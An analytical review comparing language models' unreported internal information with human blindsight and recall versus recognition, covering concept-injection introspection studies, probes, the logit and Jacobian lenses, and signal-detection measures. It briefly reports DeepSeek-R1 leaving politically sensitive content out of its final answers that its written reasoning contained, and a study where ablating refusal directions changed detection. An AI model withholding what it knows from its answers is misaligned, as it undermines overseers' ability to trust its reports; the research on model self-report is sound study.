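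The 0.6B model resembles a person who denies seeing a stimulus and then picks its location correctly. In both cases, a test without a cutoff reveals evidence that does not show up in answers to a yes/no question. For the model, that test is the margin's AUC, which the researcher calculates by comparing the margins for valid and invalid conclusions. The model never compares the conclusions itself.

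In the logic task, the model's bias was the opposite of GY's. GY's criterion of about +2, which sceptics use to explain his denials, made him say no too often, while the model's criterion of −6 made it accept everything. The closest human equivalent would be someone who reports a flash on every blank trial. The conservative models in FlipAct have a bias closer to GY's, as do the base models that call almost every negated statement false.

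A person's cutoff can also drift from one trial to the next, which is one explanation for why GY did better in forced choice than his yes/no answers predicted. Under greedy decoding, a model's cutoff stays at exactly zero on every trial, but the offset of its margins depends on the prompt. Two experiments with different wordings can therefore yield very different criteria for the same model.

Telling people how often a target will appear shifts their criterion, as payoffs do. Laubrock tested this in language models by telling them that 20% or 80% of the texts they were judging came from an AI rather than a person. An ideal observer who believed this would shift the log-odds of every answer by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two conditions. People usually shift by less than the ideal amount, and the six base models did too, shifting by 6% to 51% of it. After post-training, five of the six shifted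 by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, although the size of the effect depended on the wording and was partly due to scores becoming more extreme in general. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so the stated share mainly affected the criterion, as it does in people.

For the 0.6B model, researchers can also tell where the cutoff acts, which Michel and Lau and their opponents dispute for blindsight. Greedy decoding compares two output scores after the last layer, and replacing that comparison restores most of the accuracy without changing any hidden state. This cutoff is what Michel and Lau call a response criterion, meaning that it affects only the report.

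## What models can report about their own internal states

Almost all the gaps described so far in language models are mistakes about the world, whereas DB's denial that he saw anything was a report about himself. To find a counterpart in a language model, a researcher has to ask the model about itself and know the right answer.

A model can describe itself fluently without consulting its own state, because it was trained on a great deal of text about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked nine models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, for instance how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behaviour just as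 well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). The study tested predictions of behaviour, but reports about internal states could be generic in the same way.

Researchers get around this by changing the state themselves. They alter a model's hidden states while it reads a text, ask whether it noticed anything, and compare its answers with those from sham trials, in which they alter nothing. Sham trials serve the same purpose as blank trials in human experiments. The text is the same in altered and sham trials, so the model can distinguish them only through its hidden states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a version of this method in 2025 and found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the change on about 20% of trials.

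### Asking a model whether something changed

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Each trial started with an ordinary benchmark question. On some runs he altered the hidden states at layer 16, and on paired sham runs he left them unchanged. Before the model wrote anything about the benchmark question, he asked it whether its computation had changed and how sure it was.

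The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They reported a change 0.14 percentage points more often when there had been one than when there had not, or about 16 extra reports. The AUC was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. The smaller experiment on all eight models gave 508 usable pairs and a pooled d′ of 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04. Two of the eight contributed only 10 and 12 pairs because most of their replies were unreadable.

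Ferrara also ran an equivalence test to put an upper limit on any effect he could have missed, and concluded that the AUC of the two models is less than 0.0015 above chance. That bound is looser than it looks, because d′ moved from 0.004 to −0.122 when he counted unreadable replies as no evidence of a change instead of dropping them. Neither figure suggests that the models could detect the change.

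Linear probes on the same two models could tell altered runs from sham runs. They classified 46 of 48 new examples correctly for Qwen (95.8%) and 36 of 48 for Mistral (75%), and they made no errors at the deeper layers Ferrara tested. He concludes that the information is in the activations but does not reach the models' reports.

The probe result supports this less strongly than it seems to. Ferrara had changed the hidden states himself, so a classifier trained on labelled examples of changed and unchanged states should find a difference. The probes also read an average over all the prompt's tokens, whereas a model computes its answer from the hidden state at the last token. Attention can carry information from earlier tokens to the last one, but the probes do not show that it did.

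As a stronger control, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report changes, using 400 altered and 400 sham examples. It then answered correctly on all 200 test trials, which consisted of 100 changes in directions not used in training and 100 sham trials. The reported d′ of 5.15 is the maximum for 100 trials of each kind under the usual correction. The network can therefore use such a change in its answer, and the scoring can detect when a model does so.

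Before it was trained on the 800 examples, the model had no examples of what an altered computation is like, whereas a person in a vision experiment already knows what seeing a flash is like. The untrained model therefore may not have been failing to report something it had registered.

The three models below had the same null result for different reasons. The last column covers trials on which Ferrara applied a random change at the same layer.

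| Model | Reports a change when altered | Reports a change on sham trials | Reports a change after a random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 7% | 5% | 38% |

Qwen nearly always answered "no" and Mistral nearly always answered "yes." GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, hardly ever reported the intended change, but it reported the random one on 38% of trials, compared with about 5% of sham trials (d′ of about 1.4). Ferrara takes such results to mean that reports respond to disturbance in general, not to the particular thing he altered. But he had asked whether the computation had changed, and after a random change "yes" is the correct answer. Before concluding that GLM detected the change, one would have to rule out that the disturbance made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

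### The push towards yes

Sham trials can expose a model that always says yes, but not one that says yes to every question only when its internal states have been altered. Such a model will say yes more often on altered trials than on sham trials, just as it would if it had noticed the alteration.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used Lindsey's steering technique, concept injection. To inject "trumpets", a researcher takes the model's hidden states for that word, subtracts the average for unrelated words, and steers along the resulting direction while the model reads a sentence. Hahami and colleagues then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought, and measured the difference between its logits for YES and NO.

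The injections shifted the model's yes/no answers in general, not only its answers about the injection. Without an injection, the margin between YES and NO averaged −3.96, a strong preference for NO. The strongest injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, and the margin moved the right way from the baseline on 97.3% of trials. This is weak evidence of detection, because the same injection raised the margin by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the change was almost identical for the two kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999.

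Hahami and colleagues next ran a test that the model could not pass just by being pushed towards answering yes. The model read ten sentences and had to say which one carried an injection. At the best layer and strength, it was right 88% of the time, where chance is 10%. By the set-size formula for forced choice, that is a d′ of about 2.9. When two sentences carried injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came in the later layers.

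The result resembles blindsight in that the model's average answer to the detection question stayed at NO even under the strongest first-layer injection, much as DB denied seeing patches that he could point to. But on the trials where the model chose a sentence, it did not deny detecting an injection, because Hahami and colleagues had already written the start of its reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and left it only the number to fill in.

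The researchers also traced how the model could do this. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the layer after the injection shifted their attention most towards the altered sentence. The model may therefore have picked whichever sentence stood out, and might have given the same number if asked which sentence was the saddest. That question would be the counterpart of the underwater question, but the study describes no such control. The 88% therefore shows that an injection can steer a choice to the right sentence, but not that the model used the injection to answer a question about itself.

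### A signal that fades before the answer

In these experiments the injection was still in place as the model answered, or it directly affected the sentence in question. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated the injection from the question. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. In the next turn, they asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They had removed the vector before asking, so any trace of the injection could remain only in what the model had stored about the earlier text.

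When asked whether a concept had been injected, the model assigned the word "yes" an average probability, over nine concepts, of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how a transformer might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the average probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

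A rough check using log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], indicates that the document let more of the injection's effect reach the output, rather than only making the model readier to say "yes." Without the document, the injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by about 0.4. If the document had only shifted the model's criterion, the injection would have added the same 0.4 with the document present, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to about 1.2%. Instead, it added about 4.4. The model's fault without the document therefore differs from that of the small logic model that answered YES to everything, which needed only a new cutoff.

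Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the effect went when the model denied it. The lens applies the model's output stage to the hidden states of an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 of 64, was largest around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. At its largest, the probability of "yes" under injection was close to 100%. The output stage normally reads only the last layer, so the model did not give a "yes" at layer 60 and then withdraw it. The difference is still real, because the same lens was applied to both sets of trials.

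They suggest several possible reasons for the drop. For example, training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unlike anything in its training text. They did not test these explanations, but they cite work by Macar and colleagues on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. In that work, removing the directions in the model's hidden states associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

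Here too, injection may make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested for this with questions that have obvious answers, and found that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. But this control could miss a general push towards yes, because if the probability starts at 0.001%, adding 4.4 to the log-odds raises it only to about 0.08%. On questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection moved the answer by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than it moved the answer to the detection question.

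Two other results count against a general push. Replacing the concept vector with random noise of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. The model could also often tell which concept it had received. In this test it saw a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and had to give a number. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the result by mutual information,

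I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where i is the injected concept and j the chosen one. It is zero if the choices are unrelated to the injections, and 3.17 bits if all nine are always right. The document raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt gave 1.66. A push towards "yes" could not do that, since the answer was a number.

Accuracy varied widely by concept. With the document, the model chose correctly 99.7% of the time for programming and 95.6% for truth, but across all concepts it chose programming 43% of the time and truth 32%. It almost never recognised cats or bread. These figures come from layer 62 because this signal also weakened before the output.

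Results also depended heavily on the prompt, with balanced accuracy ranging from about 42% to 84% over 24 prompts. The highest figure came from a vague question about whether any concept seemed "particularly salient", preceded by meaningless filler text. A model could answer that question from the injected concept itself, without representing that anyone had put it there. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model began to claim injections on 97% of the trials that had none. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that responses and hidden states carry information about which concept was injected, not that the model monitors its own states.

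### Noticing something without knowing what

A model that picks a concept from a list doesn't have to come up with the concept itself. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) instead let two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, reply freely. They injected 821 concepts, one at a time, at many layers and strengths, and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about.

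At the best layer, 53.9% of Qwen's intelligible replies and 31.7% of Llama's included a claim to detect something. Neither model made this claim on any sham trial, but with only 30 sham trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models named the concept correctly much less often, on at most 13.9% of trials at any layer for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

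The models often made the same wrong guess. Qwen answered "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 replies in which it named a wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. A model that could partly read the concept should have made related errors, such as "bread" for "flour". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models register that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often invent explanations for their own mental processes.

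Continued injection during a reply makes a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, which could explain many of the correct names without any recognition. Three further experiments by Lederman and Mahowald fit this explanation. Putting the injected word into the model's earlier reply helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Stopping the injection before the reply began hardly changed detection, but it made correct names much rarer at the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

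On this view, the models' choices from a list in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment show that the injected concept persisted, not that the models recognised it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also found that the ability to name the concept was greatest under a prompt where detection was at chance. A person who could say which shape had appeared, but not whether one had, would look like a blindsight patient. However, the evidence for this resemblance comes from reading layer 62, not from anything the model wrote.

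Models' claims to detect an injection also need checking for a bias towards answering yes, and Lederman and Mahowald used more demanding controls than obvious factual questions. They asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, whether it now felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as it did about itself. At one of the other layers, it still said yes to the question about hands on 29% of trials and to the question about the cow on 16.3% of intelligible trials. It claimed to have injected thoughts of its own more often than that, so it seems to detect some injections, though fewer than the raw rate suggests.

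They too found a signal that weakened in the late layers. On trials where the models said no, injection often made the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" 10 to 1,000 times higher in the middle layers, but the ratio then fell. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection lowered this ratio, the opposite of what Hahami and colleagues saw in a model with 8 billion parameters. A general push towards yes therefore does not seem to explain the higher ratio in the larger models' middle layers.

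### When confidence varies and the answer does not

Psychologists who doubt a yes/no report can look at confidence instead, which is possible for one model in Ferrara's data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "no change" on all 94 readable altered trials and all 96 readable sham trials. Its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 on altered trials and 0.86 on sham trials. A randomly drawn sham trial ranked higher in confidence than a randomly drawn altered trial 64.7% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5.

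The model was more confident in "no change" on sham trials, where that answer is right, than on altered trials, where it is wrong. Under the zero-correlation criterion, this link between confidence and accuracy counts against unconscious knowledge. The pattern resembles blind insight, but a single stream of evidence explains it more simply. If evidence for a change never reached the model's cutoff for answering "yes", the model would always answer "no", and its confidence in that answer would drop as the evidence approached the cutoff.

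Ferrara gives Qwen a d′ of zero for its yes/no answers and treats the model as unable to report the change in words. But Qwen never answers yes, so d′ can be computed only with a correction, and that correction produces the zero. The AUC of exactly 0.500 also implies that he scored the answers themselves, since logit margins would vary from trial to trial. Those margins might be higher on altered trials than on sham trials, just as they were higher for valid than for invalid conclusions in the saturated logic model. If so, Qwen has a misplaced cutoff, as that model did, but on a question about itself.

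Ferrara picked out the confidence signal, with an AUC of 0.647, as the largest of eight. Its 95% interval, 0.572 to 0.723, is far enough above chance that this selection probably does not explain it. The next largest signal, for GLM-4-9B, was only 0.571 when scored the same way, and the lower end of its interval was just above 0.5. Confidence fell by 0.24 on average, but with an AUC of only 0.647, it must have stayed the same on most altered trials and collapsed on a minority. Some disturbances may simply have damaged the model's ability to produce a sensible number.

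Stated confidence is text the model generates, so it depends on decoding and habits of phrasing. Researchers read the probability of the answer token before decoding, and it may not match the stated confidence. With no document to read, the 32-billion-parameter model in *Latent Introspection* gave "no" a probability of over 99% with or without an injection. If it had stated that probability as its confidence, it would have sounded equally certain both times. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stated confidence moved by 24 points. The models, changes and prompts all differ, so this comparison does not show which measure is the better guide. To find out, an experiment would have to collect both measures on the same trials.

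The guessing criterion would be a more direct test, and researchers could apply it by adapting Hahami and colleagues' localisation task. The model would first say whether it had any idea which sentence carried the injection, and then choose one regardless, without researchers writing any part of its answer. Ferrara's results suggest that the model would need a firm instruction to choose. When he asked three models which layer he had altered, they said they couldn't tell on 967 of 1,184 trials and offered a number on only 88. As with people, it would still be unclear how little confidence counts as "guessing", so researchers would need to compare the model's choices in the localisation task with its stated confidence over the whole range.

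### Representations that are ready for report

In the experiments above, researchers make a change to a model and check whether the model reports it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead looked for whatever the company's Claude models are likely to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would alter what the model goes on to write, averaged over many contexts. Unlike the logit lens, it accounts for the later layers, so it can identify a concept that the model is likely to mention well after the current word.

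Gurnee and colleagues call the representations their method identifies the J-space, and argue that it works like a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, most processing in the brain is automatic, and a small part of it becomes available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use. The researchers say that the model can similarly report the contents of the J-space, call them up on request and use them as unspoken steps in reasoning.

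In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still converse fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

Part of this follows from the method, because the lens selects representations by their effect on later words. It would be surprising if the model could not report them. The evidence that the same representations carry silent reasoning and serve many tasks is more informative, because nothing in the definition guarantees either property. The effect of blocking the J-space is harder to interpret, because multi-step tasks depend on intermediate results. Removing the concepts a model is about to use could damage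 those tasks whether or not the concepts belong to a single shared workspace.

Anthropic also invited comment from outside experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey while the report was being revised, partly in response to their questions. That is closer scrutiny than most preprints receive, but it does not replace replication by people outside the company on a model whose hidden states anyone can inspect.

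When a probe finds a signal that the model does not mention, the signal may lie outside the J-space, where the model cannot readily put it into words. It may also lie inside the J-space and disappear later, as the "yes" in *Latent Introspection* seems to do in the last few layers. Running the Jacobian lens on Ferrara's altered trials before and after Qwen was trained to report them would show whether training moved the signal into the J-space or only changed what happened to it afterwards.

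## Do the gaps parallel unconscious perception, or recall and recognition?

A "yes" that appears at layer 60 and fades before the output looks more like DB's situation than a wrong word for "grandmother" does. The requirements for a valid dissociation in people allow a closer comparison. Two of them are easy to meet with language models. Both tests can measure the same feature, as long as one doesn't require an explanation while the other requires only a letter, and researchers can evaluate selected cases on fresh data.

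The table covers the rest, showing whether the two tests use the same trials, whether they avoid a cutoff or include blank trials, whether there is enough data to show that the report carries no information, and whether confidence fails to separate right responses from wrong ones. The last column shows whether the system makes both responses itself, as people in these experiments always do. "Yes" means that at least one experiment meets the requirement, so each row shows the best case for a gap. For comparison, the bottom row gives the ratings for Amerio and colleagues' experiment with people.

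| Gap | Same trials | No cutoff | Enough data | Confidence uninformative | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, wrong written answer | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Right written answer, wrong verdict | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Right answer found by a probe, wrong output | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Misplaced threshold | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Failed report on an internal state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
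| People judging line offsets | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

When a model chooses the right answer but writes a wrong one, the two responses usually come from different prompts, and the list of options contains the answer. DB's forced choices, by contrast, did not give him a better look at the patch. Likelihood scoring can avoid this problem, because a researcher can score the candidates with the same prompt that led to the wrong answer. Writing an answer involves no yes/no cutoff, but the right answer still has to outrank every rival. A few failures are weak evidence that the information is inaccessible, since ten samples often recovered answers that Wen and colleagues' pruned model had missed. In Cacioli's data, models generally gave higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, so something like confidence tracked accuracy.

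The grammar test for the reverse gap has no cutoff in either format. But the larger models' explicit judgements were mostly above chance and only less accurate than their direct scores, whereas someone with no awareness would judge at chance. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores behind the yes/no verdicts ranked right categories above wrong ones almost perfectly, even though the model answered that olives are not fruit.

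Researchers can apply a probe to the hidden states from the same run that produced a wrong answer, and they can rank candidate answers without setting a cutoff. However, it is the researchers' classifier that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the model's output scores also separate them, though less well.

The small logic model that answered YES to everything easily meets two requirements, but most of its gap closes once the researcher moves the cutoff for answering YES. GY's gap for static targets remained even after Azzopardi and Cowey accounted for his response criterion.

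Failed reports on internal states come closest to the human experiments. Ferrara used sham trials and thousands of pairs, but one model's confidence differed between altered and sham trials, and a trained probe did the discriminating rather than the model. In Hahami and colleagues' localisation task, the model itself picked the altered sentence, but the researchers had already written its claim to have detected something. A version in which the model reported freely before choosing would meet more of the requirements than any experiment in the table.

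*Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) proposes two signatures of blindsight-like behaviour in healthy people. Both are also useful tests for models. The first is that the usual mathematical relation between yes/no detection and forced choice breaks down. The second is that people fail to tell their correct answers from their errors, as GY's bets also suggested. The small logic model shows neither signature. With a better cutoff, its yes/no accuracy matches the sensitivity of its margins, and it gives YES a higher probability when YES is right.

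### What researchers have claimed

At least one paper, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), compares a gap in language models to a human failure of awareness. Four models that accept images received the same pictures, which contained a disc or a star that did not belong there. They were told in one condition to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and in the other to describe everything they saw, including anything unexpected or artificial. The models mentioned the disc in 0% to 70% of their replies when counting, compared with 67% to 96% when describing everything.

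GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it in nearly every open description. The study calls this "a machine analogue of the invisible-gorilla result". The evidence for this effect comes from a small set of pictures. The reported p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ matches an exact paired test in which 21 pictures change in one direction and none in the other (2 × (½)²¹).

A model that is told to count ribs and replies "twelve" has not denied seeing a star, whereas people with inattentional blindness say they noticed nothing unusual when asked. Asking the model the same question afterwards would not reproduce the human test, because the picture stays in the model's input and the model can process it again after reading the question. In Nartker and colleagues' experiments, the red line was gone before anyone asked about it. A closer copy would remove the picture before the question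 and leave the model only what it had stored while counting, much as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed their injected vector.

A model may also leave out information that it could have reported. Ferrara cites work on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in which the written reasoning contained politically sensitive content that the final answers systematically omitted. The model had already put the information into words, so its absence from the answer looks more like withholding than a lack of access.

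Other researchers use the vocabulary of consciousness science but limit what they mean by it. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) look for signs of a global workspace in models that combine images and text. They state in a footnote that "conscious" refers to functional properties and that they do not claim the models have subjective experience. Ferrara likewise says his results concern the flow of information, not consciousness or self-awareness.

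### The case for the parallel

Two families of theories best support the parallel. In global workspace theory, information outside the shared workspace can still guide a particular response, such as pointing, but the person can't report it or use it freely.

Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious only if the person also represents themselves as having it. Phillips describes how supporters of these theories use blindsight as evidence. If GY can discriminate stimuli without being aware of them, they argue, visual processing alone is not enough for consciousness. They conclude that consciousness also depends on higher cognitive processes involving the prefrontal cortex.

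Both theories describe unconscious processing by what the information can and cannot do, so researchers can look for the same pattern in a language model. The argument for the parallel can be reconstructed as follows. In people, information that guides some responses but is unavailable for report counts as unconscious. Language models also contain such information. The gaps in language models therefore have the structure of unconscious processing, whether or not a model ever has conscious states. Huang and Wang give a workspace analysis, and Ferrara places the kind of access he tests within higher-order theories, but neither paper draws this conclusion.

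Huang and Wang's experiments are relevant to the second premise. They adapted the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers had used to find what Claude is ready to put into words, so that it can also be applied to the part of a model that processes images. The lens turns a hidden state into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary. If the model is shown a picture of a bicycle, for example, the higher the word "bicycle" ranks, the more accessible the concept is taken to be.

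They report that the question changes which concepts are accessible, so asking about an object's colour brings out different information from asking what the object is. When they altered the representation of a concept, answers that depended on it through several steps of reasoning changed too. They also trained a model to connect images with words and tested it at several stages. Concepts became readable early, but the model could reliably bring out the right concept for a question only later.

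A partly trained model of this kind therefore contains information that it cannot yet select when a question calls for it, which is roughly what the parallel requires. But the lens measures how states affect the words a model writes, so it may miss information that guides behaviour but that the model can never put into words. That kind of information is the most like DB's.

The first premise is too permissive as it stands. A pocket calculator carries more digits internally than it displays, and the hidden digits affect later results, but nobody thinks of them as unconscious perceptions. Villuri and colleagues make a related point about language models when they treat a verdict in the hidden state as something that is ordinarily lost before the answer and expressed only in special cases.

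A gap therefore does not show that a model is organised like a brain with a workspace. To show that, the defender needs a contrast inside the model between information available to many processes and information available to only a few. The J-space is one candidate for the widely available kind.

### Objections and replies

Several authors supply parts of the case against the parallel, but the comparisons with patients and the replies below are mostly reconstructions.

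The simplest objection is that a free answer is a claim about a fact, while DB was describing his own experience when he denied seeing the stimuli. A person learning Hindi who mistakenly wrote *dadiji* for a maternal grandmother would not be showing unconscious perception.

A defender can reply that experimenters often infer awareness from ordinary statements about the world. If someone says "the line was on the left", most researchers would take this as a sign that they saw the line, even though the statement doesn't mention their experience. Workspace theory explains why, since information in the workspace can be used in any statement.

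The reply works less well for wrong statements. A person might say "left" when the line was on the right because they saw it badly, misremembered it or misspoke. A researcher can't conclude that the person was unaware of the line unless the person denies seeing it, or at least claims to be guessing. The reply therefore helps with gaps in which a model describes its own state or says it doesn't know the answer, but not with ordinary factual errors.

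Another objection is that a probe is a classifier trained by the researcher, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses the information the probe detects. Neuroscientists can likewise train a classifier to work out from a brain scan which of two patterns a person was looking at, but this shows only that the brain carries the information. Blindsight is remarkable because patients use the information themselves, as DB did when he pointed.

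*To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine models on questions about pictures, then replaced the pictures with blank images. The rate of made-up answers to the blank images ranged from 1.1% to 99.4% across models. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last text token could still tell blank images from real ones, though this is an easy task because a blank image differs from a photograph in almost every respect. According to the paper, the probe does not show whether the model uses the signal when answering.

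One reply is to measure what the model itself is inclined to write. *To See or To Please* does this with statements that acknowledge the missing picture, such as "The image is completely black". For each statement a, it calculates how much more probable the blank image makes it and takes the largest increase:

LAD = max over a of [S(a | blank image) − S(a | real image)]

where S is the average log-probability per token, given the same question. If S rises by 1 for a statement of seven tokens, the whole statement becomes e⁷, or about 1,100, times more probable. It may still be much less probable than a made-up answer. Unlike a probe, this measure shows that the blank image changes the model's own tendency to report the problem, even when the model never does.

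Researchers can also intervene on a model. Laubrock changed a base model's answers by copying in a few hidden states from a trained one. Experiments on people rarely allow this control because, as Ferrara points out, an experimenter cannot set a specific representation in someone's brain and then ask about it. The probe objection is strong against a probe used alone, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, but weaker once an intervention shows that the information affects the output.

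A third difficulty is that the gaps run in both directions. In people, the subjective threshold should never lie below the objective one. Language models, however, sometimes choose an answer they cannot write and sometimes write an answer they then reject, so the two abilities can't be ordered on a single scale of strength. It is also unclear which response should count as the report, since the written answer corresponds to the denial in the first gap and to the correct guess in the second.

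However, gaps in both directions can arise from a single source of information. Suppose a model has the same information in both tests but fails each one on a random 20% of questions, independently of the other. It will then answer 16% of questions correctly only when it chooses, and another 16% only when it writes. The small clinical comparison in *ClinEdge* had roughly this pattern.

The human ordering is not strict either. The group in *Blind Insight* chose at chance but was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and the patient SL reported some awareness on tasks where she performed at chance. A defender of the parallel could use these cases to argue that it doesn't need a fixed order, but would then have to say in advance which response counts as the report. Otherwise, any difference between two tests would confirm the parallel. A model's statement about its own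 state is the natural choice, but most of the experiments did not ask for one.

The missing baseline is a deeper problem, because blindsight is a loss measured against normal sight. Phillips quotes GY saying "I've lost all the vision to my right", and describes a test in which GY had to signal whenever he saw a bright white spot, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, on a dimly lit white background. GY responded to spots along the vertical midline and near the centre of his gaze, areas served by surviving visual cortex, but consistently failed to report spots farther into his blind field.

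GY's denials of awareness in his blind field are informative because his reports about his sighted field are informative too. Experiments that equalise his performance on the two sides depend on this contrast, and *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* likewise describes blindsight as valuable because visual abilities stay fairly similar while awareness differs. Researchers have not established any condition in which a language model consciously perceives something, so they have no baseline for calling its other states unconscious.

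A defender might answer that reporting can have a baseline even if experience does not. Wen and colleagues' pruning experiment is the closest thing to a lesion study, because the intact model wrote answers that the pruned model could only choose. Ferrara's training experiment also allows a comparison, because the same network learned to report changes it had previously missed. Huang and Wang's early and late stages of training could be compared in the same way.

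With these baselines, a researcher can say that a model has lost or gained access to information. That is enough for someone who thinks consciousness is just access of the right kind. Others infer experience from access in people partly because they know what seeing is like and assume that other people's brains work similarly. They have no comparable assumption for language models. The objection therefore rules out any claim that a model perceives unconsciously in the sense that DB may have, but it doesn't rule out a parallel in access.

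### Recognition usually beats recall

Memory research offers a parallel that does not require a conscious baseline. Koriat (2000) uses Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone's 1966 distinction between information available in memory and information accessible at a given moment. A person who fails to retrieve an acquaintance's name may still recall it later or pick it out from a list.

Access also varies from one attempt to the next. In a 1967 experiment by Tulving, people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half the words on all three tests. A language model sampled repeatedly also gives the right answer on only some attempts, though this variation comes from a random draw that the researcher controls.

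Psychologists once explained why recognition is easier than recall by dividing recall into two steps. A person first generates candidate words, then checks whether each is the right one. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so only the check remains. If this explanation were complete, people would recognise every word they can recall, and a language model would accept every correct answer it can write.

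People sometimes fail to recognise words they can recall. In Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?*, sixteen people learned 48 pairs of words until they could complete the list perfectly twice, then failed to recognise about 10% of the second words in the pairs. Tulving concluded that recall can be better than recognition when its cues give better access to the memory than the cues in the recognition test do. Thomson and Tulving describe a reviewer who had objected strongly to an earlier claim of this kind, that a familiar association helps recall only if it matches the way the person took in the word.

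Tulving and Thomson's 1973 experiment produced a much larger effect. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes its four phases.

1. People studied pairs such as whisky–WATER. They had to learn the word in capitals, and the instructions told them that the other word might help them remember it.
2. They saw a new word, such as lake, and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. Many of them wrote "water".
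3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that had appeared in capitals in the first phase.
4. They saw the original cue, whisky, and tried to recall the word that went with it.

In the third phase, people recognised only 24% of the words they had generated themselves, but in the fourth phase they recalled 63% of the words. The percentages have different bases, since the 24% leaves out words that people didn't generate, but the difference is too large for that to explain easily.

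Tulving and Thomson proposed that people store a word together with the sense in which they met it. "Whisky" brings back water as something to drink, while "lake" suggests water as something to swim in, so the word "water" on the person's own list was a poor cue for the memory. Results for individual words fit this idea in part. More than half of the people who generated "cut" or "bug" recognised it, but nobody recognised "water", "cold" or "light", each of which at least 13 people had generated.

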